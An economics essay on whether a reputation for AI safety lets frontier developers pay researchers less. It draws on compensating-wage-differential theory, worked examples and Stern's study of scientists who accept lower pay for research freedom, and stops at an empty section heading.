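# Can a reputation for safety lower an AI developer's labour costs? Mission-driven recruiting, wage discounts and the cost of safety

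## The argument that careful developers can hire for less

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies differ in how much they do to stop their models causing harm. To prevent harm, a company may assign staff and computing power to safety work, delay or restrict releases, and refuse some business. What it gives up in these ways is its safety cost. A rival can avoid much of this cost, so a careful company risks falling behind.

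Many AI researchers worry about what the technology could do. According to one argument, they will therefore accept less pay from a developer they trust, or stay with it longer, and if the effect is big enough, the developer will recover part of what it spends on safety.

### Why safety can be a handicap

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, gave an early account of the problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They define responsible development as testing a system during development, evaluating its social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. This takes resources that a developer could have used to finish a less constrained system sooner. The more valuable it is to be first, the more the developer gives up. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals' prospects worsen, which gives them a reason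 to cut theirs too. The companies can end up in roughly the same positions in the race, but with riskier products.

The pressure is not uniform. Askell and colleagues concede that followers sometimes do better than pioneers, because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. Drug companies are also in a hurry but do not race to the bottom in the same way. Askell and colleagues think this is most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers make those companies pay for unsafe products. AI developers pay for less of the harm they cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many AI harms fall on third parties. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model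 and several others compete to build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider, which is the role frontier developers mostly play, may invest too little because it does not collect the full value its safety work creates for the rest of the chain.

Askell and colleagues describe the choice as a game between two companies. Let a be what a company expects to gain if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if only its rival is, and d if neither is. Let p be the probability it assigns to the rival being careful. Then care pays when

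p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

A saving on wages, s, would go on the left-hand side, and mostly into b. Researchers who want a careful employer have to accept its terms only while there is no other. Once the rival is careful too, they can play one company off against the other, and the saving shrinks. The condition becomes, roughly,

p·a + (1 − p)·(b + s) > p·c + (1 − p)·d

So the saving helps a careful company most when it has paid for safety and its rival has not, which is the case it has most reason to fear.

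Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a related but different strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says Anthropic has tried to make AI companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, quotes him saying in 2024 that after about five such messages the other company has a team doing the same thing. That is good for safety, but it also reduces whatever advantage Anthropic had as an employer, and the wage saving with it.

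### The market for AI researchers

Only a few companies compete for this small group of workers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the leading developers as tightly connected companies that invest in one another, use the same cloud providers and hire from the same small pool.

Researchers are paid mainly in salary and shares. Salary is a cash amount known in advance. Equity pay comes as share grants, which give the employee shares in the company, or rights to them, whose worth depends on the company's later value. Grants usually vest, meaning that the employee comes to own the shares in instalments, commonly over four years, and forfeits the unvested remainder on leaving. Total compensation is the sum of salary, bonus, benefits and the value of share grants.

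Shares can make up most of an AI developer's staff costs. OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 staff on average in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, or about £2.3 million each, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, BriefTea's digest of a Guardian report, puts salaries at £87 million and shares at £168 million, nearly two-thirds of the total. Anthropic's employees cost it $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 a month each, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Over a year that would be about $1.3 million each. The average covers all employees, and sought-after researchers probably cost more.

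宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI salaries, argues that pay is so high because employers bid according to what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. On this view, part of the pay is a premium for working on the current bottleneck, and it will disappear when the bottleneck moves. Reported pay figures need careful interpretation. In 2025 the press reported signing bonuses of up to $100 million at Meta, but a Meta spokesman replied that the number combined various kinds of pay.

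Researchers also move often. By a count that 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The same count puts the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years, but that is mostly because the company has grown quickly. Its research staff grew by about 150% net. If that growth took a year, at least 60% of the researchers had been there for less than twelve months, and the median would be under a year even if nobody had ever left. Low turnover doesn't necessarily show loyalty either, because some researchers may stay only because of their contracts. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports that rival companies were trying to keep elite researchers with very high pay and strict noncompetes, which bar people from joining a competitor for a time.

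Besides pay and safety, Axios lists access to computing power, influence over what the company builds, and freedom to pursue a preferred technical approach among researchers' concerns. To attract researchers, a company's caution has to matter to them alongside these factors, and it can conflict with them. Askell and colleagues name research talent among the scarce resources that the first company to develop a technology can acquire ahead of others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, likewise counts access to the best talent among the rewards of speed. If researchers prefer to join the leading company, a developer that gives up its lead for safety could lose the people it hoped to attract.

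### Four kinds of safety cost

Staff are the most visible cost of safety. A careful developer employs people to test models, study how models work and watch for misuse, and many of these people could have been improving products instead.

Safety research also needs computing power. Its experiments run on the same chips that train and serve commercial models, so chip time used for safety is unavailable for commercial work. A company can announce this spending and then not do it. Lazzaro (2024) reports in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that OpenAI presented its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future powerful systems, as vital but never gave it the resources it had promised.

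Delayed or restricted releases reduce a developer's revenue and, in a fast-moving field, weaken its competitive position. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a list of nine decisions that Amodei said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattack were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought this had probably given up much of a lead of several months. He also said that Anthropic's biology safeguards are strict enough for competitors to use them as a selling point against it.

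Refused business is revenue a company turns down. Anthropic's list includes turning away firms under Chinese control. Askell and colleagues give the older example of a company declining to build a facial recognition system because it might undermine civil liberties.

Amodei's list is a chief executive's account of his own company, and the company has presented itself differently to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus for its share sale and concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. He also noted that Anthropic would not slow development unless the rest of the industry did too.

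### The five premises

Lazzaro made an early version of the hiring argument in the press in May 2024, after a run of resignations from OpenAI. She suggested that a demonstrated commitment to safety might become increasingly important in recruiting, alongside pay packages that reportedly reached $10 million. Amodei says that responsible practices "inspire the best talent". Neither says that these people will work for less. Their claims imply a lower cost of safety only if five things are true.

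1. When workers like a feature of a job, the employer keeps part of its value as lower pay. Economists use the term compensating wage differential for the difference in pay that makes workers indifferent between a job with the feature and one without it. The employer's wage discount is the percentage by which it pays a worker less than the same worker's best outside offer, because of the feature. A worker with several eager bidders may be able to keep the whole value and concede nothing.

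2. Enough top researchers value working for a careful developer. How many is enough depends on how many jobs there are to fill. A company of fifty can staff itself with people who care intensely. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by late 2026, and a company that size also has to attract people who care only a little. The last person it must attract is the marginal worker, and that person's preferences set the discount. A company that insists on hiring only the committed avoids this difficulty but shrinks its own pool of candidates, which pushes pay back up.

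3. Researchers can tell which developers are careful. Outsiders see published policies and public statements. They do not easily see how much computing power a safety team received. If a company can win the reputation without doing the work, it can collect the discount and skip the cost, and hiring then rewards good publicity.

4. The advantage survives when much of pay is equity. A researcher who takes a lower salary from a careful developer may be giving something up for safety, or may be betting on its shares. According to Axios, some researchers want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock market listing, and a source said that Amodei himself had worried about people joining for the money. Shares can also rise so far that a discount agreed at hiring stops mattering to either side.

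5. The saving is large compared with the cost of safety. A wage discount is a fraction of payroll. The cost of a delayed release depends on sales and on how close the competition is, and the cost of computing power depends on the price of chips. Nothing guarantees that these amounts are of similar size. A careful developer could really hire for less and still lose badly by being careful.

### Lower pay, longer stay, better people

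"Safety helps with hiring" can mean that the same person works for less, that the same person stays longer at the same pay, or that better people join for the same pay.

Lower pay is the easiest benefit to measure. If a researcher whose best outside offer is $1 million a year accepts 10% less to work for a careful developer, the developer saves $100,000 a year. It can spend that money on safety staff or chips, but can't use it to directly buy back four months of lost lead.

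Longer stays save money when the company would otherwise have to replace people. The usual measure is the retention rate, the share of people hired in a period who are still there after a stated time. For illustration, if the same researcher is paid the full $1 million and a departure costs the company half a year's pay in recruitment and lost work, a reputation that cuts the chance of leaving from 20% to 10% a year saves an average of $50,000 a year. The time saved may matter more than the money. Axios notes that research programmes depend on trust and long-standing teams, and that frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle remaining colleagues.

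If a careful developer hires better people at the same pay, the benefit is faster or cheaper research, not a smaller payroll. Headhunters gave 宁 a rough estimate: training a frontier model often costs more than $100 million, and one outstanding person who improves the training method might save computing power worth tens of millions. Better staff could therefore offset lost time and scarce chips, which lower pay does only indirectly. This is also the advantage closest to what Amodei claims.

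Adding the three together in full would be a mistake, because they draw on the same preference. Suppose a researcher values working for a careful company at $100,000 a year. The company can pay her $100,000 less than its rivals would, but then she is no harder to poach than anyone else. Or it can match their offers, and a rival then has to add $100,000 to move her. A company may get some of each benefit, since people differ. If a colleague values the same thing at $300,000 and takes the same pay cut, a rival still has to add $200,000 to its usual offer to move her.

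Average pay doesn't show which of these is happening. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* reports that Amodei's worry about recruits motivated by money met the reply that his company pays the most. That might mean there is no discount, or it might equally mean that Anthropic attracts people who could have earned even more elsewhere. Economists call this problem ability bias. Better workers tend to get both higher pay and better jobs, so comparing pay between companies can hide a discount that each worker accepts. To find the discount, one would need to know what another employer offered the same person.

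## How a job feature that workers like can lower its wage

The first of the five premises is that an employer can keep part of the value of a feature workers like by paying them less. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that wages vary with "the ease or hardship, the cleanliness or dirtiness" of the work, and with how honourable people think it. *Non-Wage Amenities* (Mas, 2025), a survey of research on job features other than pay, traces the subject to this remark. Smith reasoned that if one job were better than another in pay and everything else, people would move to it until the advantage disappeared. He concluded that the "whole of the advantages and disadvantages" of different jobs in a neighbourhood, rather than pay alone, tends towards equality. *Equalizing wage differentials* (Williams, 2015), a set of MIT lecture notes, repeats his example of public hangmen, who earned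 more because the task was obnoxious. By the same reasoning, an employer can pay less for a job that people like for reasons other than money and still fill it.

Sherwin Rosen, an American economist, turned this idea into a model of a whole market. Economists still use the simple version in his "The Theory of Equalizing Differences" (1986), which Williams sets out step by step. In Rosen's model, a worker sells labour and at the same time buys the features of the job, so the wage is the net result of both transactions.

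His example has clean jobs and dirty jobs. Each worker has a number Z, the extra pay she would need to take a dirty job instead of a clean one. The market has a single wage gap between the two kinds of job, Δw, and a worker takes a dirty job if Δw is more than her Z. Employers differ too. Each has a cost per worker, B, of keeping the workplace clean, and it pays this cost if B is less than Δw. The gap settles where the share of workers willing to do dirty work equals the share of jobs that are dirty:

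G(Δw) = 1 − F(Δw)

Here G(Δw) is the share of workers whose Z is below the wage gap, and F(Δw) is the share of employers whose B is below it. People who mind dirt least end up in the dirty jobs, and employers that can clean up cheaply run the clean ones. Rosen (1996), in *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*, describes the theory as a way of assigning workers to jobs. The gap measures the tastes of only the marginal workers, who are nearly indifferent between the two kinds of job. Most other workers would stay in their jobs even if the gap changed a lot.

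### A thousand researchers

For AI developers, the clean job is one with a careful company. Suppose a researcher would give up v dollars a year to work for a careful developer instead of its rival. If the rival pays W, she accepts the careful developer's wage w when

w + v ≥ W

Take 1,000 equally able researchers whose v runs evenly from $0 to $200,000. There is one careful developer, it pays everyone the same, and it cannot see anyone's v. If it pays d less than the rival, everyone with a v of at least d will join. To fill N jobs it can therefore set the discount at

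d = $200,000 × (1 − N/1,000)

and its total saving is N × d.

| Researchers hired | Discount for each | Developer's saving | Surplus researchers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $160,000 | $32 million | $4 million |
| 500 | $100,000 | $50 million | $25 million |
| 800 | $40,000 | $32 million | $64 million |

The surplus is the difference between the pay researchers would have given up and the pay they do give up. With 200 jobs, the developer hires only people who care a great deal about safety, and it saves most of what they would give up. With 800 jobs, it must attract someone who would give up only $40,000, and it offers the same wage to those who would give up more. Together, the 800 researchers value the company's care about safety at $96 million a year, and the company saves a third of that in wages.

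Beyond 500 hires, each further hire reduces the total saving. To attract the 801st researcher, the developer has to raise everyone's pay by $200, which costs $160,000 for the existing 800. The new recruit accepts $39,800 less than the rival pays, so hiring her costs about $120,000 more than the rival's wage.

These results depend on how the values are distributed as well as on their average, so they can't be worked out from a survey that reports only the average. Suppose half the researchers do not care and v runs evenly from $0 to $400,000 among the rest. The average is still $100,000. A developer hiring 200 can now get a discount of $240,000 on each salary and save $48 million, but one hiring 500 gets no discount.

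Safety also differs from a feature like health insurance, which costs more with each person hired, because a decision to delay a release affects the whole staff at once. Mas calls such features public goods. An employer choosing how much of them to provide should compare the cost with the pay cut per worker multiplied by the number of workers. Mas assumes that all workers have the same tastes, which favours large employers because a small cut from each of many people adds up. If tastes vary, a larger staff increases the total saving only up to a point. For example, if careful practices cost the developer in the table $40 million a year in total, the saving covers that cost with 500 researchers but not with 200 or 800.

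### When a second developer becomes careful

If a second developer adopts the same practices and also needs 200 researchers, the market has 400 careful jobs, and the last person needed to fill them values such a job at $120,000. The second developer can therefore fill its jobs only if its discount is no more than $120,000. The first has to match that, because its staff will leave for the second if it keeps its discount at $160,000. Its saving falls from $32 million to $24 million, although neither its own practices nor the researchers' views have changed. If each company needs 400 people, the discount is $40,000 and each saves $16 million. If each needs 500, there is no discount.

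How many companies follow depends on what care costs them. In Rosen's model, an employer provides the feature when the discount is larger than its own cost per worker. If care cost every developer $60,000 per researcher, developers would keep adopting it until 700 of the 1,000 jobs were careful and the discount had fallen to $60,000. If care cost $250,000 per researcher, more than any researcher in the example would give up in pay, no developer would adopt it to save on wages. Mas adds that if new companies can enter freely, only those that provide the feature most cheaply survive in the long run, and competition passes the gains to workers.

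A smaller discount would not prove that researchers had stopped caring about safety. Mas gives a similar warning about dangerous work. When employers make most workplaces safe, the few dangerous jobs left go to the people who mind danger least, so the extra pay for danger can fall even if nobody's tastes have changed.

A researcher might prefer one careful developer to another. If she values the first company's approach to safety at $150,000 and the second's at $110,000, the first can pay her $40,000 less. In *Labor Market Matching, Wages, and Amenities*, Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) used Swedish records of who worked where and for how much, and found that workers agree on which companies pay most but disagree on which they would rather work for. Such differences in preference would let a careful developer keep part of its wage discount even if a competitor copied its policies.

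### Who keeps the value

Rosen assumed that workers and employers have perfect information about the market. In practice, a researcher hears from a few employers at a time, and an employer may take months to fill a vacancy. Economists call these obstacles search frictions. *Hedonic Wages and Labor Market Search* (Hwang, Mortensen and Reed, 1998) showed that when a model includes them, the combinations of pay and features on offer generally bear little resemblance to what workers want.

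Mas gives a simplified version in which the employer has some power to set wages. A company earns p from each worker, pays a wage w, and provides an amount a of some feature at a cost of c per unit. The worker values the feature at h(a), so the job as a whole is worth V = w + h(a) to her. The number of people who will work for the company, m(V), rises with V. The company first provides the feature up to the point where another dollar spent on it would be worth just a dollar to workers. Then it sets the wage so that

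V + m(V)/m′(V) = p − ca + h(a)

where m′(V) is the rate at which m rises with V. The right-hand side is everything the job produces for both parties. A company that can provide the feature cheaply has more to lose from an unfilled job, and it therefore makes the whole job more attractive. It does not take the full value of the feature out of pay.

Suppose the number of willing workers rises linearly with V, starting from zero at some minimum value. Half of any increase in the right-hand side then goes to workers. If care costs a developer $40,000 per researcher and is worth $140,000 to each of them, the job produces $100,000 more value than the same job at a careless rival, and the researcher gets $50,000 of it. The developer therefore pays her $90,000 less than the rival would, which is the $140,000 that care is worth to her minus her $50,000 share. Now suppose that each of the developer's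 researchers also brings in $300,000 more than the rival's do. Half of that, $150,000, goes to her, so the developer pays $60,000 more than the rival. Care still lowers the developer's pay by $90,000 per researcher, but a comparison of the two companies' pay wouldn't show this.

Companies share profits with staff for other reasons too. Higher pay reduces turnover and can improve morale. Mas also quotes a 1950 remark that when managers "can easily afford to pay high wages, they tend to do so".

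The discount also depends on how pay is negotiated. With a uniform pay scale, the marginal worker's v sets everyone's discount. A company that bargained with each person separately might lower each person's pay by their full v. In the example, it would save $36 million with 200 researchers, $75 million with 500 and $96 million with 800, and the saving would no longer shrink as the company grew. But the company would have to know how much pay each researcher was willing to give up, and those willing to give up the most have good reason to hide it. Mas cites a conjecture by the labour economist Richard Freeman that employees prefer not to tell employers such things.

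Individual bargaining also lets a researcher make employers bid against each other, as they do in Lamadon and colleagues' model when a worker has an outside offer. For the scarcest researchers, the wage discount a careful developer gets depends heavily on whether the runner-up in the bidding is careful too. Suppose an outstanding researcher is worth up to $1 million a year to every developer and would accept $100,000 less to work for a careful one. If only one bidder is careful, it can hire her for just over $900,000, so its reputation saves it nearly $100,000. If two are careful, they bid each other up to $1 million, and she gets a careful employer without taking a pay cut.

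People with scarce skills can also capture the gain. Mas suggests that good working conditions may depend on a limited supply of managers who know how to create them cheaply, and that employers will bid up those managers' pay until the managers collect the benefit. If a developer's careful practices depend on a handful of people, it could end up paying them what it saves on everyone else.

The example also made all the researchers equally able. If they are not, a pay cut first drives away the people with the best alternatives. Mas models this with a worker who accepts a job if w + θ ≥ s, where θ is her personal liking for the employer and s is her skill, which determines what she could earn elsewhere. The gap between what an average recruit produces and what she earns is

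pS × (1 − e) / (1 + k)

Here S is the recruits' average skill and p is the price of what they produce. When the wage rises by 1%, the number of recruits rises by k% and their average skill by e%. If k is 3, the employer keeps a quarter of what its recruits produce when e is 0, an eighth when e is 0.5, and nothing when e is 1. In a study Mas cites, Emanuel and Harrington estimated that e was close to 1 for an American company.

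The formula assumes that how much workers like an employer is unrelated to their skill. If the most skilled AI researchers were also the most worried about safety, a careful developer could cut pay with less damage than the formula implies. If they were less worried than average, the cut would do more damage.

Even a real discount may not appear in pay, because an employer that improves one feature of a job can save on others. After safety inspections at American factories, up to 40% of what workers gave up in return for greater safety came out of fringe benefits, according to work by Lee and Taylor that Mas reviews. A careful developer could likewise recover some of its costs through longer hours or a smaller benefits budget.

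### Why pay comparisons often have the wrong sign

Rosen traced ability bias partly to the fact that people with more earning power "spend" some of it on pleasanter work, in a passage from 1986 that Healthcare Economist's *Labor Economics* (2012) reproduces. Differences between employers add a second distortion, because profitable companies often offer both higher pay and better conditions. In rough terms,

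observed pay gap = difference due to ability + difference due to the employer − wage discount

Remote work in the United States shows how large the first two terms can be. Before the pandemic, Mas and Pallais found that workers would on average give up about 8% of their pay to work from home. Yet jobs that allowed it paid about 10% more than apparently similar jobs that did not. Differences in ability and between employers must account for this 18-point gap. Mas calculates that the companies or jobs offering remote work would have to be at least 21% more productive to explain it. The true figure is probably higher, since there is evidence that less productive workers are more likely to choose to work from home when their employer gives them the option.

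Hwang, Reed and Hubbard (1992), in *Compensating Wage Differentials and Unobserved Productivity*, found that unmeasured ability could bias the usual estimates by a surprisingly large amount. One remedy is to follow the same people from job to job, since much of a person's ability stays the same. Brown had already tried this in 1980, in *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market*, with a survey of young American men. Many of the estimates still had the wrong sign, with unpleasant jobs appearing to pay less. One possible reason is that Brown had no direct measure of each man's working conditions and used averages for the man's occupation instead.

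Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, used much better data, covering every job in Brazil from 2003 to 2010, to measure how pay changes with the risk of being killed at work. Mas reports four of their estimates, each for one extra death a year per 1,000 full-time workers. With no adjustments, pay was about 16% lower in the riskier job. After they adjusted for education, occupation, industry and other observable characteristics, it was about 32% higher. Following the same workers from job to job cut this to about 4%. Also accounting for differences between employers raised it to about 19%, their preferred estimate.

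The drop to 4% probably arises because people often start in jobs that are dangerous and badly paid, then move to ones that are better on both counts. In a study that follows the same people over time, risk therefore falls as pay rises, and the premium for risk seems to vanish. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, reports that across the field, following individuals reduced ability bias but exposed biases from search frictions and from workers' reasons for changing jobs. An AI researcher who moves from a start-up to a leading lab with a strong safety team, and gets a large pay rise, would distort the data in the same way.

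Compensating differentials may matter less for workers near the top. Lamadon and colleagues attribute just under half of the variation in a Swedish worker's pay across employers to these differentials. The share is more than 65% for the lowest type of worker in their model and 12% for the highest. These figures cover a whole economy and measure shares of the variation in pay, not the size of a discount. Still, they suggest that when a highly paid person earns different amounts at different companies, liked and disliked job features explain little of the difference.

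Mas describes severe publication bias in research on the extra pay for dangerous work, where researchers and regulators have tended to discard results that looked implausible. Black, Galdo and Liu reran such estimates for the US Environmental Protection Agency using several datasets. They found that small changes in method changed the results a lot and that many estimates were negative.

### Designs that measure what workers would give up

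Since the 1990s, economists have increasingly studied choices directly.

In stated-choice surveys, people compare hypothetical jobs whose pay and features vary at random. Although the choices are hypothetical, answers about ordinary working conditions have matched behaviour well. Mas and Pallais put the value of remote work at 8.4% of pay in a survey and 7.8% among real job applicants. Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, also checked their survey results against actual job choices. Mas thinks such surveys work because people have well-formed opinions about work. The method is much less reliable when respondents have no real preference, such as when they are asked what an obscure species is worth. Answers about working for "a careful AI developer" may also be less reliable, because that is harder to picture than two days a week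 at home and respondents may want to sound principled.

In a field experiment during real hiring, Mas and Pallais gave call-centre applicants a choice between a standard office job and an alternative, and varied the pay difference at random. Applicants needed about 20% more pay to accept a schedule set by the employer at short notice, but on average would give up no pay to set their own. Mas and Pallais also estimated the full range of preferences, so they could identify the marginal worker. Only about 10% of jobs at the time allowed remote work, and the worker at that margin valued it at 21% of pay, well above the 8% average. An employer offering a rare feature can therefore get a large wage discount, as the careful developer with 200 jobs does. Other researchers have since run field experiments on an employer's social purpose.

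Wissmann used a German smoking ban in bars and restaurants as a natural experiment. The study covered small part-time jobs, where pay adjusts easily and employers share little profit with staff. Daily earnings fell by 2.5% after the ban made the air cleaner. Mas calls this one of the rare studies of its kind whose result agrees in direction with Smith's theory.

Gronberg and Reed showed in 1994 that the value workers place on a job feature can also be estimated by comparing its effect on departure rates with that of pay. If a reputation for safety lowered a developer's annual departure rate by two percentage points, and raising each employee's pay by $100,000 a year lowered it by one, the reputation would be worth about $200,000 a year per employee. Applied to Dutch data on job durations, the method implies that workers would give up about half an hour's wage to avoid an hour of commuting,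 far more than ordinary pay comparisons suggest. The method assumes that the feature affects departures only by making the job more or less attractive, so noncompetes, which make it harder to leave, would distort the result.

Economists can also use records that link workers to their employers to rank companies by which ones workers leave and which they join. Sorkin did this for the United States, where 40% of direct moves between employers are to a company that pays less. Such rankings must adjust for how many jobs each company offers, because a company that hires few people will receive few from its rivals, however many would like to join.

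For researchers in demand, the most direct evidence comes from comparing job offers that one person receives at the same time. Stern first used this approach with offers to scientists, and Williams presents it as an improvement on following people between jobs. Because the offers go to the same person, differences in ability don't bias the comparison, but the employers may still differ in what they can afford. The comparison also leaves out companies to which the person never applied, and a researcher who cares enough about safety may not apply to a developer she distrusts.

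## Scientists who accept less pay for research freedom

Economists have tried to estimate how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish research and choose their own projects. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared job offers that the same scientist received at about the same time and found that employers who let scientists publish offered them less money. He estimated the discount at 25% in a first version, circulated in 1999. Economists do not yet have a reliable estimate of how much pay people give up to work for a careful AI developer.

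### Stern's biologists

Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who wanted a permanent research post and were open to leaving academia. He found them at four American research institutions, at two job fairs and through a website where biologists posted their CVs. The survey reached 107 people with 223 job offers. Stern excluded offers for jobs outside research and people with only one offer, which left 66 people and 166 offers. Companies made 68 of these offers, and the rest came from universities, medical centres and government laboratories. The average salary offered was about $62,000.

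Stern measured employers' openness to science by asking candidates to record, for each offer, whether they could publish in outside journals, whether they could continue their current research, and how strongly the employer encouraged publication, on a scale from 1 to 5. Candidates also ranked their offers by pay, by the quality of the research environment and by freedom to choose projects. Only 16 of 53 candidates ranked the same offer first for both pay and freedom to choose projects.

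Stern had usable salary data for 123 offers. He first compared all the offers together, then added a fixed effect for each researcher. A fixed effect gives each person a separate baseline salary, so the regression compares only offers made to the same person.

| Offers compared | Effect of permission to publish on log salary (standard error) | Difference in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Across different people | +0.03 (0.18) | 3% higher |
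| Within each person's offers | −0.27 (0.11) | 24% lower |
| Same, allowing for promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | −0.24 (0.10) | 21% lower |
| Same, also allowing for type of employer | −0.18 (0.10) | 16% lower |
| Same, non-academic offers only (84 offers) | −0.14 (0.08) | 13% lower |

The first comparison shows no discount because stronger candidates tended to get offers from employers that allowed publishing. Stern estimated this ability bias at about 30% of average pay.

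The second result is imprecise. Within two standard errors, the discount could be anything from 5% to 39%. For non-academic offers, the same range runs from 26% lower pay to 2% higher. The "non-academic" label is also loose. Companies and government laboratories made only 74 offers, so the 84 non-academic offers must include some from medical centres, which can resemble universities.

A more serious weakness is that the headline discount rests on eleven people at most. Of the offers for which Stern knew whether publishing was allowed, 91% allowed it and only ten or eleven did not. Stern estimates the discount by comparing each person's offers, so only people who had both kinds of offer count towards it.

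Offers were more evenly split on whether the candidate could continue existing research, which 46% allowed. Those offers paid 22% less than the same person's other offers (coefficient −0.25, standard error 0.07), or about 10% less once Stern controlled for the type of employer and other parts of the package. When he put all his measures into one regression, the coefficient on permission to publish shrank to −0.06 (standard error 0.11), while the coefficient on continuing research was still −0.17 (standard error 0.06). These biologists may have valued choosing what to work on more than publishing the results.

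Job offers with better access to the latest equipment paid more, by about 10% for each extra point on a five-point scale, although this difference disappeared among non-academic offers. Scientists presumably like good equipment, but well-funded employers can afford both equipment and higher salaries. Access to computing power could distort pay comparisons between AI developers in the same way.

The 2004 version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* has a more cautious abstract than the working paper. It omits the 25% figure, describes the relationship between pay and science as "negative" rather than "strong negative", and replaces "scientific ability" with "perceived ability". A fixed effect captures how highly employers in general rate a candidate, and those ratings can be wrong. If employers who value science are better at judging scientists, they may make fewer but more generous offers,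 and Stern's method would then understate the discount.

### Preference and productivity

Scientists may accept less pay because they like doing science, which Stern calls the preference effect. But open science may also improve a company's research. Stern describes taking part in it as a "ticket of admission" because people who publish and go to conferences hear about discoveries earlier and can judge them better. If the company shares the resulting profit with its scientists, openness raises their pay. Stern calls this the productivity effect.

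In his model, openness changes a scientist's pay by

g × (φb − t)

Here g is the scientist's ability. For each unit of ability, b is the extra value that openness adds to her work and t is the pay she would give up for openness. She receives a share φ of the extra value. Her pay falls if t is larger than φb.

Suppose openness makes a biologist's work worth $30,000 more a year, and she gets a third of that, $10,000. Suppose she would also give up $25,000 a year to work in the open. Her pay falls by the difference, $15,000, which is less than the $25,000 that openness is worth to her. The company gains $45,000, made up of the extra $30,000 of work and the $15,000 saved on her pay, before it pays for conferences and other costs of openness. Stern's regressions measure only the equivalent of the $15,000. Their negative sign suggests that preference outweighed shared profit among his biologists,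 but the regressions can't be used to estimate either one separately.

Ability multiplies both b and t because science gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, and a few people make many of the important discoveries. An able scientist and her employer therefore both gain more from her taking part. Companies that expect to hire good scientists have the most reason to be open, so comparing the pay of different people, who may differ in ability, is misleading.

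Stern also calculated that if open companies pay 20% less and salaries are two-thirds of their research budget, they can hire nearly 15% more scientists of the same quality. Earlier research on drug companies had found that the most open were about 40% more productive than the least open. More than a third of that advantage could come from cheaper labour, without any improvement in the scientists' ideas.

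### What scientists would charge for silence

Stern could observe only the offers that employers chose to make. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering, who were about to look for work, to choose between hypothetical jobs. In an earlier survey of 1,400 life scientists, described by Sauermann and Roach in *The Price of Silence*, respondents gave the lowest salary they would accept for industrial research jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. Someone who would accept $100,000 with publishing and $118,000 without it wants 18% more pay to give it up.

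In the larger survey, the median scientist wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). That is the same as a 15% discount for an employer that allows publishing, close to Stern's 13% for non-academic offers. But 24% of respondents put no value on publishing, while some would hardly give it up for any salary. Over a third of those most likely to look for industrial research jobs would give it up for no extra pay. Some of the life scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden. In an earlier paper, *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (2011), Sauermann and Roach suggest that a company that wants publications may have to pay some of its scientists to write them.

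Scientists wanted higher pay in exchange for giving up publishing if they valued recognition from other scientists or wanted to contribute to society, and less if they cared more about money. Candidates at top universities and those who thought themselves very able also wanted more to give it up, but they expected higher salaries everywhere. An employer that wants the best people can therefore limit what it pays them by letting them publish, but it won't get them for less than it would pay an average scientist.

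These survey results are hard to reconcile with Stern's. In Rosen's model of clean and dirty jobs, the marginal worker sets the pay gap. If 9% of jobs forbid publishing and 24% of scientists don't mind, those scientists can fill all the secretive jobs without extra pay, so the market discount should be zero. Stern's biologists may have cared more about publishing than the average doctoral candidate, since they had all stayed in research after their doctorates. Secretive employers may struggle to find the people who don't mind, or may be richer in ways Stern did not measure. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since his data include so few secretive offers.

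How long a wage discount lasts depends partly on why scientists accept it. Sauermann and Roach point out that a scientist who accepts lower pay because she believes in open knowledge may go on accepting it, while one who publishes to impress other employers may soon ask for more money or leave. Stern tried to separate these motives using candidates' rankings of their job offers. Even among offers with similar career prospects, those that gave more freedom tended to rank lower for pay. His salary regressions allowed only for chances of promotion inside the organisation, so part of the discount in them could be pay that scientists gave up to build a reputation.

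### When a company should take control

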